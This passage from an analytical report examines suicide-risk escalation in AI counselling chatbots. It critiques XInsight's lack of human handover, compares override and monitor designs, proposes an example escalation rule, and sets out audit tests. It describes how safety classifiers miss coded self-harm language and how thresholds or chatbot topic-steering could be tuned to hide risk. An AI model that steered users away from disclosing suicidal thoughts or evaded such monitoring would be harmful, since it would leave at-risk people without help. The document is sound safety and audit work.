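| Coping alone | Breathing, cognitive restructuring | Little difference |
| People and places for distraction | "Friends" | No names or places |
| People to ask for help in a crisis | "Spouse, friends" | No telephone numbers, and no separation from people who only offer distraction |
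| Professionals and agencies | "Therapist" | No number, crisis line or emergency department |
| Safer surroundings | None | Missing |

The difference in warning signs matters because insomnia and irritability could just mean that Ruth has a deadline. National Jewish Health, an American hospital, suggests asking patients what they experience when they start to think about suicide. Ruth might answer that she stops replying to her sister.

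A safety plan also separates two kinds of contact. According to the US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Safety planning manual*, the first kind takes the patient's mind off suicidal thoughts without discussing them, and the second can discuss them and help resolve the crisis. The plan separates them because someone who is good company may be quite unsuited to helping in a crisis.

The sample also contains items that a safety plan lacks, such as a plan for work deadlines and words of self-encouragement. These are sensible in a plan for a man whose anxiety may return. But XInsight writes this plan at the end of the last stage, and Ruth needs a safety plan on the day she discloses suicidal thoughts.

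Software could fill much of this gap. Kaplan (2025), in *Safety Planning for Suicide*, notes that patients increasingly start safety plans themselves with online or phone apps. But Stanley and Brown require written permission for any changes to the standard form, so a company could not let a language model rewrite it without that permission.

### What the evaluation leaves out

The XInsight paper reports a perfect score for "Safety", but this measures only whether a conversation contains private or identifiable information. A chatbot could ignore Ruth's suicidal thoughts and still count as safe. XInsight and the two older systems in the comparison all scored 0.00, the best possible result.

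A clinician working remotely needs Ruth's location, a callback number and an emergency contact, all of which are identifiable information. A chatbot that asked for these details and got an answer would count as unsafe and could lose its perfect score, even though asking is the right thing to do.

The therapy scales have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues use three, and none of the 41 items, as they describe them, mentions suicide or risk assessment. The therapist gets marks on several items for keeping to an agenda, managing time well and setting homework, so XInsight would probably lose marks on all of these if it stopped in the sixth turn to bring in a clinician. The closest measure is a general rating of professionalism, which covers whether the system collects all the required symptoms and diagnostic information. XInsight scored between 7.84 and 8.79 on it, depending on the therapy,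 but one overall rating can't show whether XInsight asked about suicide.

The test cases don't cover the problem either. GPT-4o generated them from selected examples, and licensed counsellors reviewed them. They all fall into eleven categories, such as stress, family background, physical complaints and "mild to moderate mental health symptoms", and none of these is for suicidal crisis. Some clients in the emotional disorders category may have suicidal thoughts, but the published results don't report how XInsight handled them.

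Clients aged 12 to 17 make up 6.33% of the cases, which would be 19 clients if the set contains 300 cases, as the published percentages suggest. For patients under 22, the FDA's advisers wanted continuous oversight by a clinician even when a provider had prescribed the chatbot. XInsight has no such oversight, and Wang and colleagues don't describe a separate procedure for minors.

### How much a "complement" owes

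Wang and colleagues intend XInsight to "complement rather than replace professional mental health care", and they report no clinical deployment. It would be unfair to accuse them of neglecting patients or breaching a duty to them, because XInsight is a research system that has treated no one. They set out to show that dividing the work between agents improves the therapy, and their results support that, at least with GPT-4o as the evaluator.

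But they also call XInsight a "practical blueprint" for web applications, and a developer who followed it would build a service with no route to a human. That service could complement other care only if the user had some. If Ruth had a therapist, the therapist might find XInsight's notes useful, provided somebody sent them, but without one she would have no care besides XInsight.

Services with a limited role still have some duties. SAMHSA accepts that treating suicidal thoughts is often beyond an addiction programme, but expects every programme to recognise them, respond to them and help the client get care. Its protocol for counsellors has four steps: gather information, access supervision, take action and extend the action beyond the immediate situation. XInsight could gather information, but it could not carry out the other three steps because it has no supervisor to consult and no action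 it can take outside the conversation.

Some of the missing pieces are fairly easy to add. A fixed screening form needs no language model. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a detector for warning signs during a conversation. It reads each message together with the preceding exchange, because crisis language often emerges gradually. Its developers built it to test AI therapists, but a similar detector could run alongside XInsight.

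A full risk assessment is much harder to automate. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) lists a case in which an AI asked a depressed patient one question about self-harm and concluded that there were no safety concerns. In another, the AI asked about current suicidal thoughts but not about past attempts. Newer models may make these mistakes less often, but the clinical standard would still call for a trained clinician to do the assessment.

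One agent also couldn't supervise another. The 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline requires crisis centres to have a supervisor available at all hours, and a colleague of the same rank doesn't count. An extra agent that reviewed the Routing agent's choices would be closer to a colleague, and it would have no licence and no authority to send anyone.

The table shows whether XInsight meets each of the thirteen duties drawn from the American and English standards. A duty counts as needing a person if any essential part of it needs one, even if software could do the rest.

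| Duty | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Screen | Added software | XInsight has no screening questions, but a fixed form could show them in their original wording and repeat them |
| 2. Ask directly | Added software | A detector could trigger a fixed question about suicide |
| 3. Assess | Needs a person | The standard requires a trained clinician to explore thoughts, plans and history |
| 4. Judge acuity | Needs a person | Software can flag an acute positive, but a human must carry out the urgent evaluation |
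| 5. Keep care open | Met | XInsight has no risk score, so it can't use a low one to refuse or end help |
| 6. Stay in contact | Needs a person | XInsight can keep talking, but nobody is there to take over or to call back if the connection fails |
| 7. Make a safety plan | Added software | An app can guide the user through all six steps, though plans seem to work better with follow-up calls |
| 8. Involve others | Needs a person | Software can explain confidentiality and ask for consent, but someone must decide when danger justifies acting without it |
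| 9. Prepare for distance | Needs a person | Software can collect a location and contacts, but the service also needs a clinician who may lawfully practise there |
| 10. Follow up | Needs a person | Software can schedule the call within 48 hours, and a trained person has to make it |
| 11. Document | Added software | The notes need fixed fields for disclosures, decisions and reasons, and a way to reach the next clinician |
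| 12. Consult and supervise | Needs a person | The supervisor must be licensed and able to step in during the conversation |
| 13. Check performance | Needs a person | Software can log what happened, but someone must investigate missed cases, train staff and correct failures |

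## How a compulsory escalation rule could be built and tested

XInsight cannot bring in a person, but other developers have published rules that interrupt a system when a user seems at risk. The rules differ in what triggers them, what they override and whether they notify anyone outside the conversation.

### The problem in 2019

Researchers were working on escalation before counselling chatbots ran on large language models. For *Considering patient safety in autonomous e-mental health systems* (2019), Tielman, Neerincx and colleagues interviewed eight experts and wrote three protocols for software that delivers therapy without a therapist. They recognised that having a person check for risk limits how many users a system can serve, and that an anonymous web service has no phone numbers for its users.

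Their detection protocol uses warning phrases or screening questions to decide whether the user needs a human. Where no questionnaire offers a cut-off, the decision depends on how long the problem has lasted, how severe it is and whether it is getting worse. By default, the protocol refers the user if at least two of the three answers are bad. It advises against asking about suicide until there is some sign of it, because asking might prompt the idea. NHS England's newer guidance rejects that concern, so a rule written today could screen everyone for suicide risk.

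The automatic-referral protocol requires the user's consent in advance. If a caregiver is free, the software announces the handover and the caregiver takes over. If nobody is free and the user is in crisis, the software alerts a caregiver, tells the user when to expect contact, suggests ways to stay safe until then and gives a number to call, which the user can also use if the network fails. If the user is not in crisis, the software asks them to get in touch, and the caregiver steps in only if they haven't done so within a set time.

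Tielman and colleagues proposed persuading anonymous users to see a professional. They asked 160 people to imagine having sleeping problems and to chat with a virtual agent. People whose imagined situation left room for doubt about seeking care were more willing to see a professional if the agent tried to persuade them than if it gave contact details or accepted a refusal. However, imagined sleeping problems are very different from a suicidal crisis, and they did not test the other two protocols.

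### Four systems with an override

*Mind Companion* (Kamber, Brogna and colleagues, 2026) describes a speaking avatar for use under a clinician's supervision. If its safety classifier labels a statement as a crisis, the system ends the conversation, shows emergency numbers and locks the user out until a clinician has reviewed the case. But the paper mentions no alert to the clinician and no deadline for the review. If a user discloses suicidal thoughts on a Friday night and the clinician doesn't check until Monday, the user is locked out all weekend without hearing from the clinician.

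DySRec is a chatbot that selects psychological questionnaires, and it runs in a mobile app with more than 5,000 users. As Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DySRec*, explain, a separate Risk agent continuously computes a score,

*R* = σ(α*E* + β*K* + γ*L* + δ*S*),

from emotional volatility (*E*), high-risk keywords (*K*), unusual language (*L*) and the severity of earlier results (*S*). The Greek letters inside the brackets are weights, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Above 0.85, a "hard-constraint override" halts the assessment, displays emergency resources and notifies a human supervisor.

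The override is a hard rule, but a weighted score is a risky way to trigger it. Suppose, using invented weights and inputs, that all the weights are 1 and Ruth calmly writes that she is going to kill herself. If *K* is 1, *E* is 0.2 and the other inputs are 0, the score is 0.77 and the override doesn't trigger. An explicit statement of intent should trigger the override by itself, however calm the user sounds. Li and colleagues report no test of how well the Risk agent detects danger.

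*Copewell* (Yenikent, Vinijtrongjit and Ng, 2026) describes a wellness app that assigns users to one of four AI agents according to their mood. Another AI agent, the Ethics Supervisor, monitors every conversation. If it detects signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, it overrides the other agents and sends a crisis reply with a fixed structure, first acknowledging the user's distress and then offering local helplines. This makes referral more predictable, but no person receives an alert.

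*PsychēChat* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that checks whether its draft replies could harm the user. One agent predicts how the user might react to a draft, for example with silence or anger, and another judges whether the draft could make things worse. The counselling agent then rewrites it until no risk remains. These checks cover harm from the reply, not the danger the user is already in, so a gentle answer to Ruth's disclosure could pass at the first attempt without anyone learning that she is suicidal.

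| Design | Trigger | What it overrides | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 automatic referral | Risk severe enough for human care | The conversation, if a caregiver is free | A caregiver |
| Mind Companion | A statement classed as a crisis | The whole conversation | A clinician, at the review |
| DySRec | A risk score above 0.85 | The assessment | A human supervisor |
| Copewell | Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The active agent | Nobody |
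| PsychēChat | A draft reply that could do harm | The draft | Nobody |

### When to check, and with what

Mind Companion checks every statement during the conversation, as a live handover requires, but it starts replying before the check has finished, so the results affect the next reply rather than the current one. The check takes 1.93 seconds on average, so waiting for it would delay each reply by about two seconds, which is tolerable in a text chat but awkward in speech.

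A check after the session costs less to run and can cover the whole conversation. Mind Companion's classifier reads only the current statement, so it probably wouldn't flag Ruth's remark that she feels calm because everything is taken care of. A service could run one check during the session to allow a handover and another afterwards to catch risk that emerged gradually.

Even a detector that reads the earlier conversation at every turn can flag risk late. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a safety layer from the digital health company Sword Health on simulated conversations. Psychologists identified a risk of self-harm or harm to others in 264 of them. The safety layer flagged 55% of these at the same turn as the psychologists, but 21% at least two turns later.

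That layer is separate from the counselling model. A small classifier flags possible risk, a slower model confirms it, and the layer gives the counselling model a protocol for its reply. With the layer on, the estimated chance of a response psychologists considered proper rose from 28.3% to 87.5% for one model and from 62.9% to 88.5% for another. These responses contained safety questions and crisis resources, but nobody was on call. Still, the results suggest that a service can add a safety layer without retraining its chatbot, and can test or replace the layer separately.

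The counselling model may detect risk that a separate classifier misses. In their audit of Ash, Stamatis and colleagues confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that the classifier had missed, and the counselling model had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not flag it, but the counselling model recognised the meaning. It therefore makes sense to let either component raise an alert and to let neither cancel the other's, although this will produce more false alerts.

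The rule also needs a default for unclear cases. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settle four rules for chatbot replies, such as when a reply must include a crisis resource. A language model extracts facts from the conversation, and ordinary code applies the rules, using the more cautious value when a fact is unclear. This system had a false-alarm rate of 48.1% for crises, compared with 28.4% for a language model that judged the conversations directly. The trainees kept the cautious default after seeing its effect on false alarms, although there is no evidence that it catches crises the alternatives would miss. False alarms are easier to accept if an unclear message only leads the chatbot to ask a question.

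### Staying, leaving and closing the case

Locking the user out prevents the chatbot from saying anything harmful, but it leaves her alone and may teach her not to disclose suicidal thoughts again. Mind Companion locks out suicidal users but lets people with signs of delusions or mania continue talking after a warning that this may not help. The opposite seems easier to defend, since a chatbot may reinforce a delusion, while a suicidal person needs company until someone arrives. In the Sword Health tests, the safety protocol did not clearly reduce warmth and rapport with either model, though Areias and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

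If no clinician is on duty, the service can close, telephone the user later or pass the case to a crisis service with which it has an agreement. Closing doesn't mislead users about the help available, but it sends them elsewhere. The service should decide in advance which option to use and tell users how long they will really have to wait.

A named clinician should also have the authority to close an alert, because a clinician can weigh a user's retraction and be held accountable for the decision. Software could dismiss obvious false alarms in seconds and save clinicians a great deal of work, but nobody would notice its mistakes. Users should be able to decline a call, but if they could also close the alert, the rule would fail anyone who took back a disclosure out of fear.

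### An example rule

The rule below is for a counselling service whose software has a recording component and a routing component. The rule's limits and deadlines are invented. At sign-up, users complete the ASQ, agree to be contacted, and give a telephone number, their location and an emergency contact. The service confirms their location at each session.

```
ON EVERY MESSAGE, before routing or replying
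  Save the user's exact words in the record.
  Risk = the more serious of the detector's flag
         and the counselling model's flag.
  If either check fails or takes more than 5 seconds,
         treat risk as at least POSSIBLE.

TRIGGER
  If risk is POSSIBLE and the user has not answered
         the ASQ in the past hour, show it unchanged.
  Level = ACUTE   if risk is ACUTE, or the user reports
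                  thoughts of killing themselves right now.
  Level = REVIEW  if risk is POSSIBLE, or any other
                  ASQ answer is yes.
  Otherwise, continue as normal.

An acute case requires a live handover to a clinician within 2 minutes. The chatbot blocks routing, stops therapy exercises and pages the duty clinician. It shows the user a crisis line and the expected wait, and keeps talking with them. If nobody joins or the user leaves, the chatbot pages the on-call clinician to telephone the user within 10 minutes of the message. If no clinician accepts within 10 minutes, it passes the case to the partner crisis service. If the user cannot be reached within 30 minutes, a clinician decides whether to use emergency contact.

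For a case marked REVIEW, a clinician would read the user's exact words and contact the user within 24 hours. The chatbot would show a crisis line, and therapy could continue. If the deadline passed without contact, the system would page the supervisor.

CLOSING
  Only a named clinician may close an alert.
  An ACUTE alert also requires a conversation with the
         user, or a second clinician's agreement.

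LOG
  Exact words, trigger and level; times of the message, page,
  attempts and contact; decision, reason and clinician's name.
```

Ordinary code must enforce all of this, as with any hard constraint. The recording component can still write summaries, but the clinician sees the user's original words. The routing component cannot choose a therapy until the code finishes the check.

Daniel, an invented 52-year-old user, writes one afternoon that he wouldn't mind not waking up tomorrow. The detector returns "possible", and the code shows him the ASQ. He answers that he has wished he were dead but is not having thoughts of killing himself now, which puts him at the "review" level. He sees a crisis line and continues with a sleep exercise. A clinician reads his words that evening and phones him at ten the next morning. They make a safety plan, and she closes the alert after recording her reasons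 and a date for another call.

Ruth's case is more urgent. At 11:04 p.m. she writes that she is going to kill herself tonight.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11:04 | The detector returns "acute". The code blocks routing and pages the duty clinician |
| 11:05 | Ruth writes that she was joking. The alert stays open |
| 11:06 | The duty clinician is with someone else, so the code pages the on-call clinician |
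| 11:08 | Ruth closes the window |
| 11:11 | The on-call clinician telephones, gets no answer and sends a text |
| 11:19 | Ruth replies and agrees to talk |
| 12:10 | They have made a safety plan and Ruth's sister has arrived. The clinician schedules a call for the next day and closes the alert |

The service followed the rule, but the live handover never happened, and Ruth waited 15 minutes to talk to someone. An auditor who checked only for compliance would miss both facts.

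### How an auditor would test it

The logic is the easiest part to test. Lyu and colleagues used a solver, a program that can check a logical claim for every possible case, to prove seven properties of their rules, and separately ran through all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. The example rule has far fewer. The risk flag has three values, each of the ASQ's five questions can be answered yes, answered no or left blank, and a clinician is either free or not, which gives

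3 × 3⁵ × 2 = 1,458 combinations.

A computer could confirm almost instantly that none of them sends an acute user to the routing component. That check would show that the rule is consistent, but not that the detector would recognise Ruth.

The auditor needs planted cases, which are scripted users whose level of risk is known in advance. Some should state their intentions plainly, some should drop hints across several sessions or take back what they said, and some should use dark humour without being at risk. Copewell's developers ran 30 such scenarios and reported that the app detected all 30 crises, but fewer than 30 were real crises because some scenarios used frustrated exaggeration to test for false alarms. They also reported that every escalation was appropriate, yet found that the app tended to overreact to exaggeration. Even if an app detected all of 30 real crises, the lower end of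 the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be about 89%.

Auditors should also follow each case beyond the chatbot's reply. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model moves from ordinary support to urgent referral at a set threshold, and an AI judge rates the response from 1 to 5. A reply could score 5 even if the page to the clinician failed to send. AI judges can also get simple facts wrong. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, a judge marked 55 of 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource as needing one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether a resource was present, it detected one in 54 of those 55. Ordinary code can more reliably check whether a reply contains a helpline number or whether a page was delivered.

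Planted test cases can tie up clinicians whom real users need, so most should run on a copy of the system. A few should run on the live service at random hours, while an extra clinician covers for the one being tested.

The purpose of a missed-alert review is to find real users whom the software failed to flag. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the software's verdicts, which addresses part of the gap left by reviewing only flagged ones. Six conversations (1%) contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six. When a sample of *n* contains no failures, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 0.5% of all conversations. Among conversations that concern suicide or self-harm, however, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 46%, because there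 were only six. An auditor would need a much larger sample, or one that deliberately includes more conversations with faint warning signs.

Response times should be measured from the user's message to the start of a conversation with a person, and reported separately for nights and weekends because overall averages can hide long waits. If clinicians respond to 95 alerts in 10 minutes each and to five weekend alerts in 10 hours each, the median is 10 minutes and the mean is about 40 minutes.

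The share of flagged users reached also needs a fixed definition, because a one-word text and a completed assessment are different outcomes, as the Sona study showed. The auditor should count everyone flagged, including people who never answered, and report each outcome separately. For acute cases, the auditor should also report how many users got the live handover and how many got only the fallback.

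Finally, the auditor should stage outages. These drills could disable the detector, the paging service or the telephone line, disconnect a planted user in the middle of a disclosure, or create five acute cases at once. Disabling the detector would reveal a flaw in the example rule. If the detector fails while 400 people are chatting, the code will treat all of them as possibly at risk and create up to 400 alerts, which would take about 133 hours to handle at 20 minutes each. The service would need to stop new sessions and put users who report current suicidal thoughts at the front of the queue.

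### Passing on paper and failing in use

A service that passes all these tests could still become unsafe when its model or prompts change. After Lyu and colleagues revised their system, it blocked 16% of its replies to 500 borderline health prompts, up from 6%. Changes to the rules accounted for a net six of the 50 additional blocked replies, and a reworded prompt for extracting facts accounted for the rest. A company could therefore change who gets escalated without changing its escalation rule. Auditors should repeat the planted cases after every change to a model or prompt.

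Workload can weaken a rule in a similar way. Halfway through their audit, Stamatis and colleagues tightened the threshold for sending conversations to clinicians because the looser one had produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with. The change was reasonable in an audit, and all three failures found in the first half would have met the stricter threshold. But a company with too few clinicians to handle live alerts would face the same pressure, and raising the detector's threshold would reduce their workload and improve the company's response times. An auditor should therefore have to approve any change to the threshold.

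Clinicians under pressure may also close alerts without reading them properly. The log would still contain the name, reason and prompt decision that the rule requires. To detect this, auditors can compare how long each transcript was open with its length, and plant an acute test case in a run of false alarms.

Users also adapt, and someone who has had one unwelcome call may answer no to every later question about suicide risk. The service will then record fewer people at risk. Auditors could look for people who stop disclosing risk or leave the service soon after an alert, and interview some of them.

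The simplest way for a company to improve its figures is to avoid suicidal users. It could reject applicants who mention a past attempt, or have the chatbot change the subject before a user says enough to trigger an alert. Clinicians could then answer the few remaining alerts quickly. To catch this, the auditor should send in test applicants as well as test users, and count the people the service turns away.
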